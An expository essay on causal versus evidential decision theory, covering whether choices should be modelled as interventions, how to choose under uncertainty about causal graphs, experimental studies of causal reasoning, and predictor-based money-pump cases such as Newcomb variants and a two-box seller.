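The same question can arise for a person whose early commitment caused both her choice and the prediction. CDT recommends taking one box if her decision is the commitment, and both if it is what she does when she reaches the boxes, even though the graph and probabilities are the same in either case.

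## May a decision maker model a choice as an intervention?

The causal calculations so far have used do(a), which treats the choice as set from outside the causal system. But decisions have causes, and in the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is one of them. Someone who uses do(a) therefore assumes something about her own choice, as well as about what causes cancer or what the predictor knows.

### One formula, two events

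*Conditioning and Intervening* (Meek and Glymour, 1994) argues that much of the debate between CDT and EDT is misplaced. Both sides can use EDT's formula, which weights each outcome by its probability conditional on an option. They differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings the act about.

To separate the two, one adds the intervention to the graph:

cancer ← lesion → smoking ← intervention.

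The new variable can make her smoke, make her abstain, or leave her smoking to its usual causes. Smoking is now a collider, since both the lesion and the intervention can cause it. As long as the decision maker doesn't know whether she will smoke, the causal Markov condition implies that the intervention is independent of the lesion. An intervention to smoke is therefore no evidence that she will get cancer. If she conditions on the intervention, the formula gives CDT's earlier sums, which favour smoking. If she conditions on the act and assumes that no intervention occurs, it gives EDT's sums, which favour abstaining.

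If Glymour and Meek are right, causal and evidential decision theorists agree about what rationality requires but disagree about whether a person intervenes when deciding. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek took no side in that disagreement.

An agent who is unsure whether she is intervening would presumably average over the two possibilities. Suppose she thinks an intervention is equally likely to make her smoke or abstain, and she conditions only on the act. She will smoke if her credence that she is intervening is above about 56%. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is 99% accurate about people who aren't intervening, she would take both boxes only if that credence were above about 99.9%. If she instead conditions on the intervention itself, she gets CDT's advice however unlikely she thinks the intervention is, so she needs a reason to condition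 on an event she may not expect.

*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2015) developed the proposal and applied it to stranger cases, with crystal balls and time travellers. Stern reports that Hitchcock defends a "causal decision metatheory", according to which people should use causal models to make explicit their causal assumptions and the question they are asking. In the lesion case, a decision maker could be asking how likely cancer is for someone who smokes, or how likely it would be for someone made to smoke by an outside cause. The graph distinguishes these questions, but she still has to decide which one she is asking.

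### Pearl's case for the do-operator

Pearl thinks a rational agent is always asking the second question. On his view, any account of rational behaviour presupposes knowledge of how actions affect the world, so the probabilities in the formula should be those that would hold if the agent performed the action. Besides the patients who avoid the doctor, he mentions doctors who would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to patients whose gender they don't know. The following invented figures show how this could happen:

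| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women (100) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Men (100) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Everyone (200) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points for each sex. It looks harmful in the bottom row only because women took it more often and were less likely to recover anyway. If sex is the only common cause, the adjustment formula gives a recovery rate of 55% if everyone takes the drug and 45% if nobody does, so the doctor should prescribe it whether or not the patient's sex is known.

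An evidentialist can agree with this advice. When the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex, which is the common cause behind the misleading correlation, it can't influence what she prescribes. Her prescription is therefore no evidence about the patient's sex, and her own conditional credences should also be 55% and 45%. The example supports using the do-operator when a choice is an intervention, but the chooser in Newcomb's problem has no assurance that her choice is independent of her predisposition.

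Pearl also argues that causal models explain counterfactuals better than Lewis's account in terms of the most similar possible worlds. People can differ about which worlds are similar, but they largely agree about causal claims, and a brain could store and use a model of mechanisms. These may be good reasons to compute the effects of interventions as Pearl does, but they don't show that someone standing in front of the boxes should count her choice as an intervention. Pearl assumes she should when he writes every option in his formula as do(X = x).

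### Is there anything to condition on?

A causal model doesn't have to list every cause of every variable. It can group a variable's other causes into an "error term", provided they are independent of the causes it lists. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz argues that interventions depend on these error terms.

In Schwarz's example, researchers run a trial of a substance that health-conscious people tend to take anyway, and pay some participants to take it. The payment is a cause of taking the substance that is unrelated to caring about one's health.

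A decision maker can condition on an intervention only if her act has a possible cause that is independent of its other causes. Schwarz argues that a real choice need not be an intervention in this technical sense, even if she is free to take either option.

Take a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Its errors could arise in either of two ways:

- The predisposition always determines the choice, but the predictor misreads the predisposition in 1% of cases.
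- The predictor always reads the predisposition correctly, but in 2% of cases something unrelated sets the choice, to one box or to both equally often. Half of these choices match the prediction by luck.

The prediction matches the choice equally often in both models, but only the second allows an intervention on the choice. In the first, no cause of the choice is independent of the predisposition, so the agent has no intervention to condition on. The predisposition graph in the previous section is a model of the first kind.

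Schwarz argues that decision theory applies even to someone whose predisposition fixes what she does. An interventionist might object that such a person has no choice, so decision theory does not apply to her. Schwarz answers that she lacks free will only in the strong sense that requires her choice not to be determined by earlier causes, and it is controversial whether humans have that kind of freedom or whether the idea makes sense. Almost nobody thinks that robots have it, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory because they want to program them.

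### Whose intervention is it?

Even when an independent cause exists, it may have nothing to do with the agent's deliberation. Suppose the 2% of cases in the second model come from random electromagnetic fluctuations in people's muscles, which sometimes make a person take one box and sometimes both. These fluctuations are independent of the person's predisposition, so they count as interventions.

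The chooser can now condition on the fluctuations. Assuming that the predictor expects one-boxing half the time, the chance that the box is full is 50% whether a fluctuation makes her take one box or both. Taking both therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, which agrees with CDT. But Schwarz thinks this is the wrong way to evaluate her options, because she has no control over the fluctuations, which need not even respond to what she believes and wants. She wants to know what to decide, but she would be working out how good it would be for her arm to twitch one way or the other.

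### Supposing an intervention

One could reply that do(a) stands for a supposition rather than an event. The decision maker supposes that she takes one box, keeps fixed everything that her choice doesn't cause, and works out what would follow. In his guide to exotic choice, Stern says that one can read Pearl's P(o | do(a)) this way, even though it looks like a conditional probability.

This answers both objections. A person can suppose that she acts against her predisposition even if nothing could make her do so, and she needn't imagine a twitch. But she can no longer use the formula that the two camps were going to share. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, points out that Glymour and Meek already treat interventions as hypothetical. If she is certain that she isn't intervening, an intervention has probability zero for her, and the standard definition of conditional probability doesn't apply.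 She can still suppose the intervention, but she is then considering what would be likely given a hypothetical act, whereas EDT uses what is likely given the actual one. The two camps therefore still disagree about how to choose.

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber tries to preserve the unified view by arguing that someone who learns that an act has been *made* true learns more than that it is true, and should condition on everything she has learned. To do so, she keeps the background circumstances as they are, whatever they may be, and changes only the act and its effects. Huber concludes that one version of CDT is a form of EDT, for agents whose evidence includes the information that they alone brought about the act.

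Huber's calculation can take the form of the adjustment formula, with the direct causes of the act defining the groups. If half of all choosers have each predisposition, the probability that the opaque box would be full if she took one box is

P(full | one box, disposed to take one) × 0.5 + P(full | one box, disposed to take both) × 0.5.

When the predisposition always determines the choice, nobody who is disposed to take both boxes ever takes one. The second conditional probability is therefore undefined, just as P(cancer | abstain, lesion) would be if everyone with the lesion smoked. Huber acknowledges that such conditions can have probability zero and says that one can consult the causal model instead. Under the model, the probability is 1%, because the prediction depends only on the predisposition, and the sum is then 50%. But no record of earlier choosers could include a case that tests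 the 1% figure, so the chooser has to trust the model.

The decision maker may also lack the evidence that Huber's account requires. Huber says that a decision maker's evidence *often* includes that she alone made the act true. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record suggests that a predisposition contributed to her act.

Schwarz concludes that CDT does not need interventions. He treats the chooser in Newcomb's problem as uncertain which of two causal models is true, one in which the predictor certainly expected one-boxing and one in which it certainly expected two-boxing. Within each model, she can condition on the ordinary act, without supposing that her choice has an outside cause, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The approach is essentially Lewis's, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Schwarz's further reason for preferring it concerns agents who are unsure which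 causal model is true.

### Treating the choice as open

Other interventionists still treat interventions as events, and hold that to choose is to intervene. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern describes a two-boxer who thinks that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the model, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. She admits that she is probably not intervening, since the predictor is hardly ever wrong and she has no reason to think she is an exception. But on her view, if she isn't intervening, she isn't making a genuine choice, and nothing she does could be rational or irrational. She should therefore ignore that possibility and choose as if she were intervening, by taking both boxes.

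This gives her a reason to condition on an event she considers unlikely. It also means that the advice is for someone who almost certainly isn't her. An evidentialist can adopt a less demanding idea of choice, on which a decision is hers even if the model includes its causes. She then conditions on a decision that her predisposition probably influenced, and takes one box.

A person's uncertainty about whether she will smoke isn't a reason to think that her choice and the outcome have no common cause. Plausibly, she can't deliberate about something she regards as settled, but she can leave the choice open and still believe that the lesion inclines her to smoke.

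Stern considers a stronger condition, Chance Indifference. A choice is genuine only if the chances don't favour any option, so with two options each must have a chance of 50% just before the agent decides. On this view, a lesion that gives people an 80% chance of smoking deprives them of a genuine choice about it. Stern allows that one might call the condition naive and probably false, because people come to decisions with dispositions from their genes, upbringing and personality. He doesn't object to that response, which sounds to him like the beginning of a new argument against CDT's advice, based on the interventionist's own assumptions.

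Requiring genuine choice also excludes some decisions that look ordinary. In one of the cases Gallow raised against Stern's earlier theory, a person can take $1 or $100 and learns from an oracle that she will be $100 richer. Stern now answers that if she is certain the news is true *because* of the choice she is making, she has no genuine choice, and it doesn't matter what she does. Many people will find this harder to believe than Gallow's view that she should take the $100.

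### What people do

People often seem to reason about their choices as if those choices were interventions, whether or not they are entitled to. *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (Sloman and Hagmayer, 2006) suggests that people deliberate using simplified causal models and imaginary interventions. *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) supports this with four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario, not the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, they treated choices and interventions similarly.

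In an earlier study by the same researchers, which Nichols and Danks (2007) describe in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*, participants wanted to obtain a result T, which was correlated with A. They wanted to bring about A if the researchers told them that A caused T, but were comparatively indifferent about A if told that an unobserved common cause explained the correlation. Someone who followed only the correlation would have wanted A in both cases.

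Because the participants in that study didn't have to discover the causal structure, Nichols and Danks let 48 students learn from examples which of two fertilisers made flowers bloom, and paid them $1 if their choice worked. When only one fertiliser had any effect, 45 chose it. When both worked but one was much stronger, 39 chose the stronger one. The students could use what they had learned, but these tasks don't distinguish CDT from EDT. Fertiliser use and blooming had no common cause, so the probability of blooming is the same whether one conditions on using a fertiliser or intervenes to use it.

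*Causal reasoning in decision making* (Saito and Shimazaki, 2010) did use a common cause, and asked participants to estimate probabilities given a deliberate choice, an intervention or an observation. The estimates for choices resembled those for interventions, but they didn't reflect differences in the base rate. If the participants ignored the base rate of the common cause, CDT would count this as a mistake too, even if they were right not to treat their choices as evidence of that cause. If 60% of people had the lesion instead of 30%, for example, the risk that CDT uses would rise from 18.5% to 32%, and a person who ignored the difference would misjudge her risk.

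Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss limits to causal decision making and examples of faulty causal inference, including self-deception. Their findings describe how people reason, and people may reason this way because it usually works. In many everyday choices, nobody has predicted what they will do, and no hidden condition links their choice to the outcome. They can't assume this in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor was right about 990 of 1,000 earlier choosers, even if all 1,000 thought of their choices as interventions.

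## How should one choose when unsure which causal graph is true?

Someone deciding whether to smoke in 1957 had little chance of knowing which of Fisher's three graphs was correct. In the early 1980s, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms developed a rule for this kind of uncertainty in causal decision theory. The decision maker works out the value of each act under each hypothesis about what causes what, then averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by her credence in it.

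### Averaging over hypotheses

Let K stand for a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of what depends causally on her acts. Lewis's rule gives an act *a* the expected utility

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(a, K),

where Cr(K) is her credence in K, V(a, K) is the value of the act if K is true, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The weights are the same for every act. EDT's formula can take the same form with Cr(K | a) as the weights, so an act gains value if it is evidence for a favourable hypothesis.

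Lewis argued that an agent's acts can't influence which hypothesis is true about how outcomes depend on her acts. If they could, this influence would be one more way outcomes depended on her acts. A complete hypothesis would have to include it, and that hypothesis would be true whatever she did.

Lewis's hypotheses specify the chance of everything she can't influence, and how her acts would change the chance of everything she can. The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that people can't hold such detailed propositions in mind, let alone have credences in them. Lewis suggested using ordinary conditionals, such as "if I smoked, I would get cancer", each of which covers many complete hypotheses at once. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, uses causal models instead. Each hypothesis pairs a causal graph with chances that satisfy the causal Markov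 condition, and the decision maker evaluates an intervention to perform the act:

U(a) = Σ Cr(K) × V(do(a), K).

Someone who considers two graphs, with two possible sets of chances for each, has four hypotheses to average over.

These models can be small, because they can leave out anything that isn't a common cause of the variables in them. According to Stern, an ideally rational agent would include every variable she thinks might be a common cause, and divide her credence between graphs in which it is one and graphs in which it isn't. He acknowledges that this may be too demanding for real people.

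### The break-even credence

In the smoking example, the three graphs differ in how much smoking raises the risk of cancer:

| Graph | Increase in cancer risk from smoking | Advantage of smoking over abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| smoking ← lesion → cancer | None | +10 |
| early disease → smoking | None | +10 |
| smoking → cancer | 24.1 percentage points | −14.1 |

Let *c* be her credence that smoking causes cancer. The expected advantage of smoking is then

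(1 − c) × 10 − c × 14.1 = 10 − 24.1c,

which is negative once *c* exceeds about 42%. Above that credence, CDT recommends abstaining. It makes no difference how she divides the rest of her credence between the lesion and early disease.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad cancer is. If cancer has a utility of −1,000 instead of −100, she should abstain once her credence in the third graph exceeds about 4%. So Fisher's man who gives up smoking as insurance could be right to quit even if he thinks cigarettes are very likely harmless. If cancer has a utility of −40, CDT favours smoking under all three graphs, so she should smoke whatever her credence in the third.

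She can also include graphs in which smoking accounts for part of the correlation and the lesion for the rest. With cancer at −100, only the average increase in risk matters. Suppose she is 30% confident that smoking adds 24.1 points to the risk, 20% that it adds 5, and 50% that it adds nothing. The average is 8.2 points, which is below 10, so she should smoke.

Stern's theory takes these credences as given, and more records of the same kind would not help her improve them. An evidential decision maker who adopts the population rates abstains whatever her credence in each graph, so the two theories agree above the threshold.

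Schwarz's version of the rule, which evaluates ordinary acts instead of interventions, gives the same 42%, but only if the hypotheses are detailed enough. If she treats the common-cause graph as a single hypothesis and conditions on smoking within it, smoking is still evidence of the lesion, and she gets EDT's values again. So she has to split it into two hypotheses, one where she has the lesion and one where she doesn't. Smoking then has an advantage of 10 under each, just as it did when she could find out from a test which was true. She has to split the early-disease graph in the same way.

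### Why conditioning on an intervention isn't enough

A problem arises if one tries to simplify the choice by merging all the models into one set of credences and conditioning on an intervention, which is how Glymour and Meek thought both camps could use EDT's formula. Suppose two coins either both have a 90% chance of landing heads or both have a 10% chance, with each possibility equally likely. Neither coin influences the other. Before any toss, someone should be 50% confident that the second coin will land heads. If the first coin lands heads, her confidence about the second should rise to 82%, because the coins are probably the kind that favour heads.

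Schwarz uses the same numbers to make a point of Stern's explicit. In his example, the decision maker is certain of the causal graph and knows that an intervention on her act would not affect an outcome O. She is unsure only of the chances. Under hypothesis H1, the intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9. Under H2, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent under both hypotheses, and her credence in each hypothesis is 0.5. Her other credences follow:

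- H1, given the intervention: 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9
- O, given the intervention: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- O, given no intervention: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

Suppose that O is worth 100 to her and that intervening costs 10. If she conditions on the intervention, the expected value of intervening is 82 − 10 = 72, and that of not intervening is 18. So she intervenes, paying 10 for something that has no effect on O. Cutting arrows doesn't remove the correlation between intervening and O, because it comes from her uncertainty about the chances.

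The averaging rule keeps her credence in H1 at 0.5 whichever act she evaluates. Under H1, intervening is worth 80 and not intervening 90. Under H2, the values are 0 and 10. The averages are 40 and 50, so she keeps her money.

The smoking example doesn't have this problem. If an intervention to smoke is equally likely under all three graphs, the intervention is no evidence about which graph is true, and both methods give a threshold of 42%. The methods disagree only when the intervention is more likely under some graphs than others.

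Two unrelated chances can be linked in the decision maker's credences merely because she has ruled out the cases in which one is high and the other low. The example therefore doesn't need a common cause that made both chances high or both low. If she believes there is such a cause, she should add it to her graph.

Joyce suggested to Stern that one could also avoid the problem by denying that someone with such credences faces a genuine choice. Stern replied that the person is certain that no factor in the model determines what she does, and that this seems enough to make the choice hers. The much stronger condition of Chance Indifference would exclude the example, because an intervention with a 50% chance under both hypotheses would not be evidence for either. But few people's choices meet that condition.

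An evidentialist has no reason to want the correlation removed. In Stern's version of the example, credence rises from 50% to 56%, and he calls this "good evidential reasoning". The averaging rule therefore stops a correct belief from affecting the decision maker's choice, rather than correcting a mistaken one. For the evidentialist, H1 and H2 are like the full and the empty box, and ignoring what her act indicates about them is the same error that two-boxers make. The example is a problem for causal decision theorists who thought that do(a) was enough to give the advice they wanted.

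### Causal knowledge without probabilities

Averaging requires a credence in each causal graph. People often lack these credences, but they can sometimes choose without them. If smoking is harmless under every graph that someone takes seriously, CDT recommends smoking however she divides her credence among those graphs. Vassend describes another inference from causal knowledge, which he thinks EDT can't represent.

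A computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems clear that she should leave it alone, and she can infer this from two claims:

1. Leaving the computer alone won't affect the probability that it works.
2. Any attempt to repair it will lower that probability.

The natural way to express these claims in EDT is to compare her credence that the computer will work, given each act, with her unconditional credence that it will. Vassend argues that the claims then contradict each other, because the unconditional credence must be a weighted average of the conditional ones. Suppose the computer has a 90% chance of working if she leaves it alone and a 60% chance if she tries to repair it, and that she has a 10% chance of trying. Her unconditional credence is then 87%. Leaving the computer alone raises it to 90%, so claim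 1 is false. Conditioning on a common cause, as in the tickle defence, can't restore claim 1, because her act and the outcome have no common cause in this example.

Both claims can be true in CDT. In Vassend's model, one variable influences another, and the outcome is good when the two match, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in cold weather. Suppose half of all days are cold and the heating suits the weather on 95% of days. If someone fixes the heating permanently on or off, the house will be comfortable on only half of all days. Leaving the thermostat alone keeps the causal model as it is, so the house will be comfortable on 95% of days.

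The argument has a gap, however, because Vassend assumes only that *some* assignment of probabilities to the acts fits the owner's credences. An assignment that gives leaving the computer alone a probability of 100% fits them, and then both claims are true in EDT as well. To get the contradiction, he must also assume that she might try a repair. This is reasonable for someone who is still deciding, but it also explains why her unconditional credence is lower. Her 87% includes the possibility that she will break the computer, so learning that she will leave it alone is good news, and EDT also recommends leaving it alone.

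Vassend thinks this response has real drawbacks. On his version of CDT, she can base her unconditional credence directly on the computer's past behavior. But if nobody tampered with the computer during that period, an evidentialist can use the same record to set her credence *given* that she leaves it alone.

Vassend has a better objection to evidentialists who keep two sets of probabilities, one for the computer by itself and one that takes account of what its owner might do. The natural way to distinguish the two sets is causal, and Vassend argues that if evidentialists may use any causal reasoning they like to arrive at their credences, they can copy CDT's advice everywhere. The owner probably does need a causal judgement to see that going to the cinema is a way of leaving the computer alone, but evidentialists can't copy CDT everywhere, because their credences still have to respect their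 evidence. A smoker who believes that her choice is a sign of the lesion can't replace her 33.4% with CDT's 18.5% just because she would like to smoke. So Vassend has shown that EDT has no good way to express "this act makes no difference" as a comparison with an unconditional credence, but not that EDT gives bad advice about computers.

### How people choose between causal explanations

Parents considering an expensive university may know that its graduates earn more than others, but not whether the university causes this or just admits more capable students. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, studied such choices with invented data, so they knew which explanation was correct.

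In each round, participants followed one of two or three "advisors" in deciding how much to spend on an action that might increase a bonus. Each advisor had a causal graph connecting the action, the bonus and two other variables, along with a recommended level of spending and a promised payoff. The researchers had calculated both by fitting that graph to the data. Participants knew that exactly one graph was correct. They could look up the correlation between any two variables, with or without holding a third fixed, and these correlations were enough to identify the correct graph.

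In the main experiment, 485 students in Zurich made 25 of these choices for money. Ambuehl and Thysen used the overall pattern of choices to estimate how many people used each of various criteria. They also gave a shorter, simpler version to a sample of the US general population.

| Estimated share of participants | Students | US general population |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently chose the correct graph | Almost 40% | 5% |
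| Used simple correlations but not conditional ones | 15% | 20% |
| Made no effective use of correlations | 45% | 75% |
| Favoured the advisor with the highest promise | 15% | Over 40% |
| Favoured the advisor who recommended the least spending | 30% | 40% |

The last two rows overlap with the two above them. When a graph's structure influenced students' choices, they preferred more complex graphs (23%) more often than simpler ones (10%). A second experiment, in which 279 students saw only part of the information in each round, produced similar estimates of how well people used the data.

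By the averaging rule, following the highest promise is a mistake because it treats an attractive hypothesis as a probable one. In the smoking example, someone who did this would compare the value of smoking under the lesion graph (−8.5) with the value of abstaining under the graph where smoking causes cancer (−9.4). Because −8.5 is higher, she would accept the lesion graph and smoke, even if she had good reason to think that smoking causes cancer. Choosing the lowest spending looks more like caution, and Ambuehl and Thysen suggest that people who did so may have been reluctant to pay for an action whose effects they didn't clearly understand.

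The experiment can't show whether people average, because participants had to follow a single advisor and couldn't compromise. Ambuehl and Thysen mention a rather different experiment by Kendall and Charles, in which conflicting explanations led people to choose intermediate actions. Averaging would lead to such choices, but people might also have picked a point in the middle without weighing the explanations.

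### When the true graph has no credence

The participants in Zurich could count on one of the advisors being right. Outside the laboratory, the decision maker may not have considered the true graph, and averaging can't protect her from this. Suppose she divides all her credence between the lesion and early disease, but smoking actually causes cancer. She will calculate that smoking has an advantage of 10, however bad cancer is. If cancer has a utility of −1,000, a credence of 5% in the correct graph would have been enough to make her abstain, but she gives that graph no credence, so it doesn't affect her average.

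She could set aside some credence for graphs she hasn't thought of. But to include them in the average, she needs a value for smoking under "some other graph", and she has no model from which to calculate one. The ranges worked out earlier from the population figures still limit the effect. Smoking could lower the average risk by at most 31 points or raise it by at most 69.

She reserves some credence for unknown graphs and, in this example, puts the rest in graphs where smoking is harmless. If cancer has a utility of −100, she can assume the worst about the unknown graphs and still smoke, as long as she reserves less than about 14.5% for them. If cancer has a utility of −1,000, the limit is about 1.5%. Above the limit, her choice depends on how harmful she expects smoking to be under graphs she can't describe. Both limits assume that the records come from a fair sample of people like her.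 Unnoticed selection, like the kind that misled the researcher on Muggsy's planet, would make the limits unreliable.

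## What does a wrong model of the predictor cost, and is the decision theory to blame?

A smoker who gave no credence to the true graph chose badly because of her beliefs. Critics of CDT have devised choices involving a predictor in which, they claim, people who follow CDT lose money even if all their beliefs are true. Defenders reply that the people who lose money in these examples have a bad model of the predictor, and that any theory leads to bad choices when applied to false beliefs.

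### A game worth leaving

Stuart Armstrong's example is a game that can last for many rounds. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves without penalty. A predictor forecasts her answer without using the answer itself. If the forecast is right, she loses 1 and another round begins. If it is wrong, she wins 3 and the game ends.

Suppose the player has credence *p* that the forecast is "zero" and 1 − *p* that it is "one". Her answer doesn't influence the forecast, so CDT uses the same *p* to evaluate both answers. Saying "one" wins with probability *p*, and saying "zero" wins with probability 1 − *p*. At least one of these is 50% or more, so by her estimate the better answer is worth at least

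0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1.

Leaving is worth 0, so she plays. (If she thinks the predictor may have expected her to leave, playing looks better still.)

If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the true average payoff per round is 3(1 − *a*) − *a* = 3 − 4*a*, which is negative once *a* exceeds 75%. An evidential decision maker who knows the predictor's accuracy expects this payoff from either answer and leaves when it is negative.

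| Predictor's accuracy | CDT's estimate for a round | True average for a round | True average if she plays until she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | at least +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 75% | at least +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | at least +1 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 99% | at least +1 | −0.96 | −96 |

With a 99% accurate predictor, the player eventually wins her 3, but only after 99 losses on average. If the predictor were perfect, she would keep playing and losing forever.

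Repeating the game makes it less convincing as an argument against CDT. Someone who has lost fifty rounds in a row has had fifty chances to learn, so she may just be stubborn. (Armstrong himself has proposed a remedy in which the agent learns.) An example with a single choice avoids this problem.

### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no way to randomise his choice that she can't predict.

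Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

He could have kept his dollar, and EDT tells him to.

CDT uses his credences about the prediction before he takes account of his own choice. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she expected him to buy box 1, box 2 and nothing, respectively. Each box contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so the probability that it contains money is p₀ + p₂ for box 1 and p₀ + p₁ for box 2. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. For him, that box has an expected value of at least $0.50 after subtracting its price, so CDT recommends buying it.

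Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose, so he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and values its contents at $0.75.

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem still leave with $1,000 and can say they made the best of a bad situation. The buyer, by contrast, loses money he could have kept by doing nothing. The seller also makes a profit, so someone has a reason to offer the deal.

She doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If her predictions of which box he will buy are right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the box she predicts he won't buy. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but he would lose 5.5 cents on average.

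### Paying to avoid the sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the average loss into a certain one by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will see the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, a buyer who follows CDT treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of offers that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* discusses this as one of two recent challenges from sequential choices.

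A causal decision theorist might answer that people often want to bind their later selves. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends paying to commit to one box before the brain scan that determines the prediction, and taking both boxes afterwards. EDT has a similar conflict if both boxes are transparent. It recommends committing to one box before the chooser looks, and taking both once she has seen the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these conflicts are not strong arguments against either theory. But in both cases, an event between the two choices explains the change. After the scan, the chooser can no longer influence the prediction, and after she sees the contents, her choice is no longer relevant evidence about them. No such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer's evaluation changes only because Tuesday's choice has become his present one.

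Looking ahead also complicates Armstrong's game. Suppose the player knows that the predictor is 99% accurate, and foresees that after a loss she would keep playing until she won. She expects to lose a net 96 in those later rounds. Even if she thinks she has a 50% chance of winning this round, playing is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 97 = −47, so she leaves. But if she expects to leave after one more loss, playing this round looks worth +1. She plays, probably loses, and can reason the same way again. So she goes on losing only if she considers each round by itself or keeps believing that the current round will be her last.

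### Can the buyer avoid the loss?

If the buyer had a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he could toss it to choose a box and would gain $0.50 on average. But a buyer who follows CDT never strictly prefers the toss, because he expects no more from it than from the better box. At most, CDT permits the toss when both boxes look equally good to him, and an extra cent in one of them could break the tie.

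The seller can also punish randomising. If she watches him and empties both boxes when he reaches for a coin, tossing it will make him lose his dollar. CDT then recommends picking a box without the coin, and she can predict his choice as before. A less effective seller only *predicts* whether he will toss a coin, and leaves both boxes empty if she thinks he will. If he believes she has made that prediction, he will expect empty boxes and keep his money.

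Requiring the buyer's choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once he has decided on it, doesn't help if he has no coin to toss, because none of his options is ratifiable. If he decides on either box, he should expect the money to be in the other. If he decides to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he should want to buy one. If he has a coin the seller can't predict, choosing between the boxes with an even toss is ratifiable. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty for anyone she expects to toss a coin, no option is ratifiable.

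The buyer could instead avoid the certain loss by choosing a plan for both days and following it, since refusing both offers is better than paying to cancel. Such a plan doesn't prevent him from buying a box when there is only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say when the plan should begin. If it begins just before the first decision, then being offered a peppermint on Thursday, before a brain scan on Friday, could change whether he should take one box or two on Saturday.

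Another reply is that he may be unable to settle on a single set of credences, because some sets he considers possible make box 1 probably empty and others make box 2 probably empty. Suppose he evaluates each act by the credences that are worst for it. If these give a box only a 25% chance of containing money, buying it has an expected value of −$0.25 and declining has an expected value of $0, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, the same cautious rule recommends taking both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more under every set of credences.

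This reply limits what the offer can prove, because someone can keep the dominance argument for two-boxing and still refuse the seller's boxes. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes is better than taking one in every state, but buying box 1 is better than declining only if box 1 is full. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they allow for a version of CDT modified in this way.

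### A trap in a bandit problem

According to *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models*, an adversary can trick some CDT agents into inferior choices in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among levers and learns their rewards by pulling them. The vulnerable agents follow "temporal CDT", which understands causation as physical processes ordered in time.

An invented case shows how this could happen. Before each pull, a perfect predictor puts $10 behind each lever if it expects the agent to pull the left one, and nothing behind either if it expects the right. The right lever always pays an extra $1. An agent that assumes later events can't cause earlier ones reasons that the money is already in place, so the right lever must pay $1 more. It pulls the right lever and gets $1 each time, when it would have gotten $10 by pulling the left.

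The proposed remedy is an axiom for deciding which way the arrows in a decision problem should point. It draws on structural causal models, which the paper interprets in terms of constraints on a system's sources of variation, and it uses the agent's perspective to help orient the arrows. In the invented case, an agent could regard its own pulls as the source of variation and see that the money varies with them. It would then draw an arrow from the pull to the money, and CDT would recommend the left lever. The paper reports that this "structural CDT" avoids the paper's trap and does better than temporal CDT in a series of standard decision problems.

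The remedy keeps CDT's formula but changes what counts as a cause. Someone who uses arrows to represent the effects of outside interference will object that if a technician forced the right lever down after the predictor had prepared for a left pull, the $10 would still be there. Two-boxers can therefore say that structural CDT does better by giving up the idea of causation that made them two-boxers. The axiom also has to distinguish the levers from the smoking lesion. If every correlation between an act and an earlier state became an arrow from the act to that state, CDT would advise people not to smoke to avoid giving themselves the lesion.

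### Is it only a bad model?

A decision theory recommends an act based on a person's beliefs and desires, but it isn't responsible for those beliefs. If the buyer wrongly thought the seller was guessing, EDT too would recommend buying a box. If Armstrong's player still thinks after fifty losses that the predictor has no special insight into her, she has failed to learn from experience, which is a mistake under any decision theory.

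Topper suggests that CDT's causal map leaves out its own decision function, so CDT treats its act as independent of all causal influence. This could support the objection, because if the problem is an incomplete map, the natural solution is to complete it.

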